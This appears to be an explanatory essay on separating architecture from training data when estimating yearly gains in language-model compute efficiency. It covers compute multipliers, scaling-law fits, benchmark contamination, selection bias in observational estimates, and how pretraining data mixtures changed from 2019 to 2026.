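# Separating architecture from training data when measuring gains in AI compute efficiency

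## How compute efficiency is measured and how training data can distort it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), run the network over them, and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to gradually improve its predictions of the next token. Later stages teach the model to follow instructions or to reason at length. Most studies of efficiency cover only pretraining, partly because developers publish too little about how much compute the later stages use.

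Researchers count the cost of pretraining as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in the run. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters that reads 140 billion tokens therefore takes about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

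Newer models reach a given test score with less training compute than older ones needed. According to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, the compute needed falls severalfold each year, though the error bars are very wide. Newer models usually differ from older ones in their training text as well as their architecture, which is the design of the network itself. A single test score cannot separate the effects of the two, yet people often credit the gain in compute efficiency to better architectures.

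### Held-out loss and benchmark scores

There are two common ways to grade a pretrained model. The first is held-out loss. Researchers show the model text that it did not train on and record how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next; the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for it, which in the notation above is

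L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training set grow. If a developer splits each compute budget well between parameters and tokens, the loss above E falls as a power of compute. A scaling curve plots loss, or any other measure of performance, against training compute.

Loss is precise, but it depends heavily on the text. Easy text gives a low loss whatever its value as training material, so training loss cannot be used to compare two models with different training sets. Evaluating both models on the same text can also mislead, because a model trained on similar text has an advantage. For this reason, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, call perplexity "a dataset-relative benchmark".

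*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved states of models during training), plotting each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models with the same pretraining data fell on nearly the same curve, even when one was a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and another was Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of looking back at every earlier token. Changing the pretraining data moved the models onto a different curve. Models with equal loss should therefore perform about equally on the test questions if they were trained on the same data, but may not if their data differs. This makes held-out loss a good way to compare architectures trained on the same data, but a poor way to compare datasets.

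The alternative is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. MMLU, which is common in this literature, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so guessing gets about 25. Benchmark scores allow comparison between models with different training data, but they are noisier. They also hide progress when a model scores near chance. One Mamba model that Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested never beat chance on a set of hard science questions, though its loss on the correct answers still followed the fitted curve.

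### The compute multiplier

A chart can compare an old method with a new one by plotting a scaling curve for each, with the score on the vertical axis and the logarithm of training compute on the horizontal. The vertical gap between the curves is the number of points the new method gains at equal compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute it saves at an equal score. Expressed as a ratio, the horizontal gap is called the compute multiplier, or in some papers the compute-equivalent gain. At a multiplier of 2, the new method needs half the training compute to match the old one.

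Why bother with the horizontal gap, when the vertical one is easier to read? Because points are not a common currency. Five points on one test can reflect a larger improvement than five on another, as Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, point out. Their procedure turns points into compute:

1. Train a model the old way with compute C and record its score, p.
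2. Train a model with the improvement, again with compute C, and record its score, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have reached p*.
4. The compute multiplier is C′/C.

The third step causes most of the problems, because C′ usually refers to a model that nobody has trained. It comes from extrapolating a curve for one family of models, so the multiplier is also specific to that family.

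Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, read the chart in the other direction. They start from a score that the old method reached, find the smallest budget at which the new method reaches it, and divide the old budget by the new one. The two procedures agree if the curves are parallel but give different answers if the new curve is steeper, because they measure the gap at different scores.

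### From points to compute

Many published comparisons report only a gap in points, so a reader needs a way to convert it. Suppose that over some range the old method's score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute buys. Suppose also that the new method scores θ points more at every budget. To match it, the old method needs a budget C′ such that

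a + b × log₁₀(C′) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + θ

The a cancels, which leaves log₁₀(C′/C) = θ/b, and so

compute multiplier = 10^(θ/b)

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute raises a test score by 10 points, and a new model beats an old one by 7 points at equal compute. The measured efficiency gain is then 10^0.7, or 5.0×. If 4 of those 7 points come from practice with the test's format rather than the network's design, the remaining 3 points correspond to a gain of only 10^0.3, or 2.0×.

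Points add, while multipliers multiply. The 4 points of practice are worth 10^0.4, or 2.5×, and 2.5 times 2.0 gives back 5.0. Anyone who subtracts the multipliers instead (5.0 minus 2.5) gets the wrong remainder. The answer also depends strongly on the slope b, as the same invented gap shows at three slopes:

| Points per tenfold compute | Whole gain (7 points) | Format practice (4 points) | Remainder (3 points) |
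|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25× | 6.3× | 4.0× |
| 10 | 5.0× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| 20 | 2.2× | 1.6× | 1.4× |

When test scores rise only slowly with compute, a modest lead in points converts to an enormous multiplier, so a small error in the slope changes the result a lot. Estimates of progress over time are just as sensitive to the slope. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the same straight line, with a combined capability score in place of a single test. It estimates the slope from families of models that share a training recipe, and the rate of progress from how much the intercept rises between older and newer models. The intercept includes the effect of everything other than compute that changed between the models, including better data.

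The straight line holds only in the middle of a test's range. Near chance, the old method's curve is flat, so b is close to zero and θ/b grows without limit. Near the ceiling, the curve flattens again, and there may be no budget at which the old method reaches the new score. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, handle the lower end by fitting a line that stays at the chance score until compute passes a threshold and then climbs. Even in the middle of the range, the trend is less regular than a neat chart suggests. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined existing data on how test performance follows from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. The formula is best treated as a quick estimate from a published gap. Researchers who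 have trained models at several budgets can instead read the multiplier off the measured curves.

Multiplying efficiency gains together gives the exact total when the gains are shares of a single measured gap, but improvements measured one at a time don't necessarily combine that way. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from a set of changes to the network and its training and got a predicted gain of 21.7×. When they made all the changes together, they measured 7.9×.

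### Architecture, model recipe and data

The architecture is the structure of the network, including its attention layers, which let each token draw on earlier ones, its normalization, and any recurrent layers. Canon layers are a typical architectural change. They mix a weighted sum of the three preceding tokens into each token's internal representation, and add less than 0.2% to the parameter count. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) tests them in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

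The model recipe includes the architecture along with the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters), the initial parameter values, the learning-rate schedule that sets the size of each update, and the remaining training settings. The data covers the sources of the text, the share each receives, the filters, and any rewriting by other models. Training on more tokens uses more compute, which the formula C ≈ 6ND already counts, so "better data" means a better choice of text for the same number of tokens.

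Researchers in the field use "algorithm" more loosely. Gundlach and colleagues use it to cover most of the training recipe, including how compute is split between parameters and tokens. Epoch AI also counts data in its newsletter, and concedes that "algorithmic progress" is then probably a misnomer. So readers cannot tell from the term "algorithmic progress" alone whether a figure includes gains from data.

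Separating architecture from training data matters because data can have a large effect on scores. Allen-Zhu compares models of 8 billion parameters, each trained on a trillion tokens, by their average score on ten benchmarks. In runs by the chipmaker Nvidia, changing only the dataset raised the average from 53.2 to 60.1. Allen-Zhu's standard Transformer, trained on the best of those datasets, scored about 62.6, and he attributes the 2.5-point difference to careful tuning. Adding Canon layers raised the score to about 63.6. On these figures, changing the data raised the average roughly seven times as much as changing the architecture did, and tuning raised it more than twice as much. The comparison is a little rough because Nvidia's scores and Allen-Zhu's come from different evaluations, but the gap between the data and architecture effects is too wide to depend on that.

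### Three ways data can pass for architecture

When a new model has both a new architecture and new training data, an outsider sees only the total gain in points. The data can add to that gain in three different ways.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, word for word or reworded. If a web crawl picks up a revision site that reprints a few hundred MMLU questions with the answer key, a model trained on that crawl can recall answers it could not have worked out. The share of its score that comes from recall gives no information about the network's design.

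Training on the test task means training a model on material of the same kind or format as a test, which doesn't require leaked questions. StableLM 2's developers, for instance, rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who coined the term, do not consider this malpractice, but they object that it distorts comparisons between models. In their experiments, newer models outperformed older ones at equal compute, but this advantage disappeared once every model had received the same task-related training.

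The third route is to tune the data mixture by benchmark results. A team trains trial models on several candidate mixtures, scores them, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The developers of Llama 3 and Gemma chose their pretraining mixtures through extensive trials like these. Such choices bring information about the tests into the training set, even though the chosen text can be free of test questions and look nothing like a test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count this as an implicit form of training on the test task. It deserves separate treatment because the remedies differ. A search for copied questions will not find it, and extra training on the test format may not even out the advantage it gives.

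Only some of these effects of training data are measurement errors. Contamination clearly is one, because the score no longer measures the ability it is supposed to measure. But if a filtered dataset lets a developer reach the same ability with half the compute, the saving is as real as one from a new attention layer. Practice with a test's format falls somewhere in between, since it does help a user who wants multiple-choice questions answered. When the gains are real, the mistake is to attribute them to architecture or to assume that a gain on one test will appear on others.

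The second assumption does fail in practice. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple selected web documents for their similarity to the practice questions of ten standard benchmarks. On those ten benchmarks, the resulting model beat models trained on two other selections from the same pool of text, but it did worse than both on a separate set of 39. Data selected for some benchmarks can still help on others. When the researchers targeted the 39 instead, the resulting model matched or beat models trained on data from standard filters, even on the ten benchmarks it had not targeted. The breadth of the target seems to matter a good deal. Epoch AI similarly argues in its newsletter that tuning to benchmarks should make readers only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models do generalise to some extent.

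### What an attribution claim has to state

A claim that an architecture is three times more efficient can't be checked unless the baseline is stated. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers (models that use only some of their parameters on each token), each trained with more compute than the last. The compute multiplier of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, an older recurrent design, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary dense Transformer. The models are the same in both comparisons, so whether they show progress depends only on the baseline.

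The gain from some improvements depends on compute scale, which means that the two curves are not parallel. In the same group's small experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one that took more compute to reach. A multiplier measured at 10¹⁷ FLOP may therefore be a poor estimate of the multiplier at 10²³ FLOP, and it can be either too high or too low.

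The measured gain also depends on the test used. With one dataset and one unfiltered control, the Apple researchers found multipliers from 1.8× on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 10.4× on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Averaging over several tests hides that spread, and the average depends on which tests are included.

Finally, anyone claiming an efficiency gain has to state what the experimenters held fixed. A claim about architecture requires at least the same training text, and preferably the same text order, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and tuning effort. Tuning effort is easy to neglect. Lourie and colleagues tested models of 4 to 34 million parameters and could not make out a scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. They needed 256 to find an accurate one. If a new design's inventors have tuned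 it for months but the baseline uses borrowed settings, the new design can show a gain on identical data that has nothing to do with architecture.

A claim that meets these conditions is narrower than the usual headline. For example, a hypothetical paper might report that at 10²¹ FLOP, with both models tuned equally and trained on the same tokens in the same order, design B reaches the held-out loss of design A with 1.4 times less compute.

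## What yearly progress estimates from published models can attribute

Most yearly progress figures are observational estimates rather than experimental results. Researchers collect models that other people have released, record each one's size, training set, score and date, and fit a curve to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score has fallen. This method costs little and can cover a decade of models that would be too expensive to retrain. Its drawback is that the models differ in many ways at once.

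### A scaling law that includes the date

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate. Its dataset contains more than 400 models with a published or newly measured perplexity on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, an older collection of largely newspaper prose. For about 231 of these models, from 2012 to 2023, the dataset also includes the publication date, the number of parameters and the size of the training set.

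They took the loss formula from the previous section and let each parameter and each token count for more the later a model appeared. If t is the number of years since some reference date, N parameters count as N × e^(g_N × t) effective parameters, and D tokens count as D × e^(g_D × t) effective tokens. The loss is then

L = A/(N × e^(g_N × t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D × t))^β

The constant E is missing because the data were too thin to pin it down, and the group found that leaving it out made no practical difference to the rate of progress. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every

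ln 2 / (g_N + g_D) years

A halving time of eight months corresponds to a combined rate of about 1.04, or 2.8 times less compute each year.

Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this model and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. In the published paper, their preferred version gives a median halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling the versions gives 7.5. The headline figure is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, equivalent to gains of 64× to 1.5× a year. An earlier version of the paper had a much narrower interval, 5 to 14 months, and a preferred estimate of 8.4 months. The preferred estimate of yearly gains therefore rose from 2.7× to 3.9× between the two papers, even though they used the same models and nearly the same method.

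Small differences in a yearly rate compound quickly. If the compute needed halves every 7.5 months, it halves about 14.4 times in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a gain of roughly 22,000×. Ho and colleagues warn against taking that figure literally. They observed no gain as large as 10,000× in their dataset, and some innovations probably help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from experiments that the gain at small compute budgets, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, is perhaps 20×.

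### What the date stands in for

In this equation, the date is the only thing that distinguishes an old model from a new one with the same number of parameters and tokens. The date's coefficients therefore capture every improvement over the years that has no variable of its own, including better attention layers, better optimizers and cleaner training text. They also capture changes in how researchers ran the evaluation, since the models used different tokenizers and ways of preparing the test text, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people may have drifted towards more flattering setups.

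The growth rate g_D measures how much less text a newer model needs to reach a given loss, which Ho and colleagues call data efficiency. Better text would reduce the amount needed, and so would a network that learns more from the same text. Ho and colleagues state in their limitations that their model cannot separate these two effects, and that the reductions they measured include both.

This matters because data efficiency accounts for most of the efficiency gains in their breakdown. They used Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors could be added. From a recurrent network of 2012 to GPT-3, they attribute 81% of the improvement to larger models and more training text, 16.8% to data efficiency and 2.1% to parameter efficiency. The eight-to-one ratio between the last two doesn't show that data quality contributed eight times as much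 as architecture, because a better architecture can also improve data efficiency. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, small changes to the fitting procedure also sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain to parameter efficiency, while the total changed much less.

In one variant, the group included a separate variable for whether a model was a Transformer. They found that Transformers had 4.6% lower loss than other models with the same inputs. At a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is equivalent to a compute multiplier of 7.2× (interval 3.3× to 45.7×), or about a fifth of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The date variable accounted for the other four fifths. No variable recorded what text each model was trained on, so the Transformer variable does not isolate the effect of architecture. If Transformers typically had better training text than the recurrent networks before them, the 4.6% includes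 some of the effect of that text.

### Estimates from benchmark scores

Perplexity on Wikipedia is a narrow measure of what people want from a recent model, so later estimates turned to benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. It then uses the straight line from the previous section, written here as

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

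where k is the slope and b the intercept. The researchers measured k within three families that each share a training recipe, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and the average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

Measuring k inside families is a real improvement. Compute and methods have both risen with time, so a slope fitted to all models at once gives compute some of the credit for better methods. The cost is that everything then depends on three short series of models. The paper reports several alternatives, which show how much the result depends on such choices:

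| Choice of method | Compute saving per year |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, average of three families | 6× |
| k from LLaMA 2 only | 4× |
| k from LLaMA 3.1 only | 20× |
| Distilled models included | 5× |
| k from all models at once | 2.7× |
| Capability regressed on compute and date together | 20× |
| Direct matching of models with similar capability (median) | 10× |

The main estimate excludes distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. Their training compute doesn't include the compute used for the larger model, so they look far more efficient than they are. Excluding them removes one way that gains from data can be mistaken for gains from better algorithms, but only where the developer has disclosed the distillation. The effects of filtered text, new data mixtures and benchmark-directed data remain in b.

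The researchers checked for benchmark tuning by comparing benchmarks from 2024 or later that a major developer had publicly reported with those that none had. Models seemed 0.12 capability units stronger on the reported ones, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the effect is negligible. On the paper's slope, 0.12 units corresponds to multiplying training compute by e^(0.12/0.168), or about double. The test can also detect only tuning that favours the reported benchmarks. If a developer's practice questions helped equally on unreported benchmarks in the same format, there would be no gap.

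Fitting lines directly to the most efficient models gives higher estimates. Aaron Scher did this in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on a composite index from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, he kept the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in that minimum. The median rate across these lines is 16× a year. A mean with subjective weights is about 60×, and he expects 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

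"Catch-up" in the title means that Scher measures how much compute a developer needs to reach a capability that somebody else has already reached. Such a developer can train on text that stronger models wrote. Epoch AI points out that this distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model without raising the level that is reachable with the largest compute budgets. Readers of Scher's post also objected that later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and that test questions leak into more training sets over time, both of which would make the lines too steep.

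Trend lines fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong for simpler reasons. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the training compute because the two companies trained their models differently. Extrapolating that difference to a year gives a gain of 5¹²×, or about 244 million×. Scher's rates are less fragile. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, someone complained about a few questionable models, and the reply was that capability levels without them still show savings of 16× to 26× a year.

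Some of the lower figures are similar, but they estimate different things, so their agreement is weak evidence for any of them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three and remarks sarcastically on how well they agree: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4× a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 3× a year from a study that compared the prices of open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. A closer comparison is a 2025 analysis by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, included in Epoch AI's list of estimates, which also gives 3× a year, though with an interval from 2× to 40×.

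### Developers choose how much compute to use

A trend in the date assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, asks what happens when they are not. To keep the algebra simple, he considers only the term for training tokens. With a developer's own advantage written as ε, it becomes

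ln L = ln B − β × (ln D + g × t + ε)

Researchers observe L, D and t, but not ε. They estimate the rate of progress g by dividing the coefficient on time by the coefficient on ln D. If developers with larger training sets also have better methods, the regression attributes the loss reduction from both to the extra text. The coefficient on ln D is then too large, so the published estimates of g are too small.

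The bias can also go the other way. Whitfill imagines Anthropic with better algorithms than its competitor xAI. If Anthropic can already release the leading model with a modest training set, it has less reason to gather a massive one. Larger training sets then tend to go with worse algorithms, so estimates understate how much more text helps and overstate the rate of progress. Economic reasoning doesn't show which pattern is more common.

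Whitfill simulated how far this could move the result, using the training set sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when ε had a correlation of 0.5 with the log of training set size, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ, and he asks readers not to take the exact magnitudes seriously.

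He also offers a rough comparison with experiments. Studies that trained models of different sizes with fixed methods found β to be about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the fit overstates the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain would be about 1.1× instead of 2.8×.

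That is probably too harsh. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. The formulas also differ. The curve fitted to the experiments levels off at E, while Ho and colleagues fitted one without E, which has to have a smaller exponent over the same range. If the total loss is 2.5 and the data term contributes 0.4 of it, an exponent of 0.37 on that term corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06 on the total. Much of the factor of nine could come from comparing an exponent on one term with an exponent on the total loss.

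The objection still holds, and it applies to data as much as to algorithms. Whitfill's ε contains whatever a developer does better than others in the same year, including how it filters its training text. To address this, he suggests running experiments or finding an event that changed developers' compute without changing their methods.

### Whether perplexity on a fixed text escapes the problem

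One defence of the eight-month figure is that it is based on perplexity. WikiText doesn't change from year to year, and filling a training set with practice exams won't make a model much better at predicting Wikipedia text. On this argument, better training data improves perplexity only slightly, so most of the measured trend must come from something else.

A small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. In Ho and colleagues' fit, the Transformer lowered loss by 4.6%, which was equivalent to using 7.2 times the compute. A change in training text that lowered loss on WikiText by the same 4.6% would be indistinguishable from the Transformer's effect. With β at 0.04, a 1% fall in loss has the same effect as multiplying the amount of training text by (1/0.99)^25, or about 1.3, and a 5% fall has the same effect as multiplying it by 3.6.

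Training text can easily shift that much towards an evaluation text without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer filters a web crawl to keep well-edited, factual prose and discard spam and forum chatter. The remaining text is more like an encyclopedia, so loss on Wikipedia articles falls and the newer model appears more efficient. The model may well be better at other things too, but it will improve more on WikiText than on the kind of text the filter discarded. Broad training sets also usually include Wikipedia itself, so a later model may have been trained on the same articles that make up the test.

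Over the whole period, the bias runs in both directions. WikiText and Penn Treebank come with their own training portions, and early recurrent networks were commonly trained only on those, so their training text matched the test almost perfectly. Developers of later models switched to broad web text, which matches less well, and more recently added large amounts of code and mathematics, which have little to do with either test. Those changes would make progress look smaller than it was. The net effect on the trend depends on which models were trained on which text, and the fit doesn't include that information.

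Measuring perplexity on a fixed text protects against distortion from practice with exam formats, but it doesn't hold constant how similar the training text is to the test text. A researcher could check for this by evaluating the same models on several kinds of text, including some written after training ended. If the trend came from better networks, it should be similar on all of them.

### The case for data as the main cause

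Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Anson Ho, who was lead author on both the 2024 estimate and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, considers his the best case for this view and partly accepts it in Epoch AI's newsletter.

The case for crediting training data starts with how little the architecture has changed. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient. It is a mixture-of-experts model with different attention and a different way of encoding word order, but it is hard to see how such changes could add up to a factor of a million. By contrast, training text has changed a great deal, from largely uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers want models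 to do well. Developers also spend heavily on training data. Surge AI, which sells human-written and human-labelled data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

Spending on data shows how much effort went into it, but not how much compute that effort saved. Ho thinks the strongest evidence on compute savings comes from synthetic data and distillation, and gives DistilBERT as an example. This small model kept 97% of the capability of BERT, the model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold saving if BERT's own training is left out. But DistilBERT required BERT to be trained first, so the first such model takes 103% of the original compute. Distillation saves compute overall when many small models share one teacher. The next section discusses how to account for text that other models wrote.

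Ho has reservations about distillation as the main explanation. Some of the estimates try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, when they should be much lower if distillation were the main cause. In the *Rosetta Stone* table, excluding distilled models raises the estimate from 5× to 6× instead of lowering it. This isn't evidence against filtering or better data mixtures, whose effects remain in both figures, and undisclosed distillation may remain too.

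His other reservation concerns scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute, so if developers had made that one switch and then only trained bigger models, an observational estimate would still show efficiency rising year after year. Some of the unexplained gain might therefore need neither better data nor a long series of new algorithms. But Ho notes that capabilities also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale and easier to explain by data.

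He concludes that both play important roles but gives no percentage for either. His best guess for the overall rate, including later training stages, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×, and he jokingly admits that the estimate could change from day to day. Millidge doesn't measure data's contribution either. His point that architectures changed little is a good reason to suspect data, but optimizers, tuning and scale could also explain the gains. Patel and Han tested the claim more directly by retraining models on old and new datasets, and a later section covers their results.

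### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, illustrate the difficulty. According to Epoch AI, they took about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on MMLU. Epoch AI converted this difference into compute using the relation between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's earlier models, and estimated a gain of 2× to 5× a year. Over a little more than five years, that is a total gain of about 37× to 4,300×.

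With training compute equal, more computing power cannot explain the better score. Several other differences can, and an outsider can deal with only some of them:

| What differs | What an outsider can find out |
|---|---|
| Training text | Little: OpenAI has not published the sources of gpt-oss-20b's text or their shares |
| Learning from larger models | Neither how much of the text such models wrote nor how much compute they used |
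| Training after pretraining | Little: OpenAI released only the finished model, with no version from before this stage |
| Reasoning before answering | A good deal: the model has adjustable reasoning effort, so a tester can lower it and compare scores |
| Architecture | The design is public, but measuring its effect means training models again |

Reasoning also complicates the conversion. GPT-3 answers at once, while gpt-oss-20b can first write out many intermediate steps, which takes extra compute each time the model is used. The models Epoch AI used for its conversion do not reason this way, so any points gpt-oss-20b gains from longer reasoning appear as a saving in training compute, even though they partly reflect this extra compute.

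Testing at low reasoning effort would reduce that problem, but the remaining gain would still combine data, later training and architecture. To isolate architecture, someone would have to train GPT-3's architecture on the newer model's text, or the newer architecture on GPT-3's text. OpenAI hasn't published either of these hybrids. The comparison is good evidence that OpenAI now gets much more from the same training compute, but it doesn't show whether the architecture is responsible for the gain.

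### Gopher, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT

In an online debate about these estimates, one participant made a comparison that seemed cleaner. It used scores on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, for three model families: Gopher, which DeepMind described in 2021, and Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with one recipe, so the participant could compare whole curves instead of single models. None of the three used distillation or text written to resemble benchmarks. Gopher reached the same scores as the other two with roughly a tenth of the compute. The participant took this as an example of a tenfold gain from better methods, although Gopher's published description contained no obvious algorithm that would explain it.

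However, the families were not trained on the same text. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT both used the Pile, a public collection with about 100 gigabytes of books. DeepMind trained Gopher on its own collection, MassiveText, which has 2.1 terabytes of books and 2.7 terabytes of news. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text. Training on long, well-edited narrative could plausibly help a model choose how a passage continues. The two families trained on the Pile are both about tenfold behind Gopher, which fits this explanation.

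Better tuning at DeepMind is an equally plausible explanation, and nobody in the debate could rule it out. Gopher led even though its developers split compute between parameters and tokens by an older, less efficient rule than the one Cerebras-GPT followed. Ho and colleagues estimate that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the largest scales. With an equally good split, Gopher's lead might have been wider, leaving more for data and tuning to explain.

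Gopher is the oldest of the three models, yet the newer ones are about 10 times less efficient. On a trend of 2.8× a year, two years of progress should have made them about 8 times more efficient. This is an example of Whitfill's ε, and it shows that differences between developers can be as large as two years of measured progress. When a dataset contains only a few models per year, its trend depends heavily on which developers happened to publish and what text they owned.

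## Recording how the training data changed

Explaining a lead like Gopher's requires a record of each model's training data, and these records vary widely in quality. Developers of fully open models release the training text along with the parameters. Open-weight developers release the parameters but describe the text only in outline, and closed developers release neither the parameters nor the text.

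### Training mixtures from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. It kept the collection private, so outside researchers rebuilt it as OpenWebText. The Pile, which the volunteer research group EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, combined 22 sources, including large shares of medical papers, books and code. In 2023, Meta trained its first Llama models mostly on web text again, but used much more of it.

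The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models provide the best record of what came next. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) lists every source in OLMo 2's training data, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does the same for its successor. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) give partial figures for 2026 models. In the table, T stands for trillion tokens and B for billion tokens. Synthetic text is text written by another model.

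| Data | Year | Amount | Published composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2020 | 825 GiB | 18% web crawl, 14% medical papers, 12% books, 10% pages linked from Reddit, 9% arXiv papers, 8% code, 16 smaller sources |
| Llama | 2023 | up to 1.4T | 82% web crawl, 4.5% each of code, Wikipedia and books, 4.5% arXiv papers and Stack Exchange |
| Llama 3 | 2024 | about 15T | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |
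| OLMo 2, main stage | 2024 | 3.9T | 95% web pages, 2% code, 2% scientific papers, 0.6% mathematics |
| OLMo 2, late stage (smallest version) | 2024 | 50B | 47% filtered web pages, 21% mathematics (mostly synthetic), 17% instruction data, 7% encyclopedias, 6% papers, 2% forum questions and answers |
| Olmo 3, main stage | 2025 | 5.9T | 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, 3% mathematical web pages, 1% arXiv papers |
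| Olmo 3, late stage | 2025 | 100B | 28% web pages, 20% code (half synthetic), 19% synthetic mathematics, 14% synthetic questions and answers, 8% synthetic reasoning, 6% instruction data, 5% PDFs |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 17T | Over 8T tokens of synthetic text generated for the Trinity models, about 6.5T of them from rewriting web text |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2026 | about 20T | Filtered and synthetic web crawl: 49% in the first phase, 38% in the second |

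Meta sorted Llama 3's text by subject and most others sort by source, so the rows aren't exactly comparable. The trend is clearer within one series. Between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, web pages fell from 95% to 76% of the main stage and code rose from 2% to 7%. Synthetic text makes up nearly 58% of Olmo 3's late stage.

Even the label "web pages" covers very different text. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filtering out spam, repetition and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. They sorted these into 24 topics with 20 quality levels each, dropped low-ranked text and repeated the highest-ranked text up to seven times. The final mixture drew on 3.15 billion web documents, a little over 1% of the original number.

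Most developers disclose far less. Alibaba reports that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, including trillions written by its own earlier models, but doesn't give the share from each source. Google gives token totals for Gemma without a breakdown. According to Walsh and colleagues, Alibaba declined to say how many tokens each size of Qwen 2.5 was trained on, beyond a maximum of 18 trillion. Outsiders can therefore calculate only an upper bound on the training compute of the Qwen 2.5 models.

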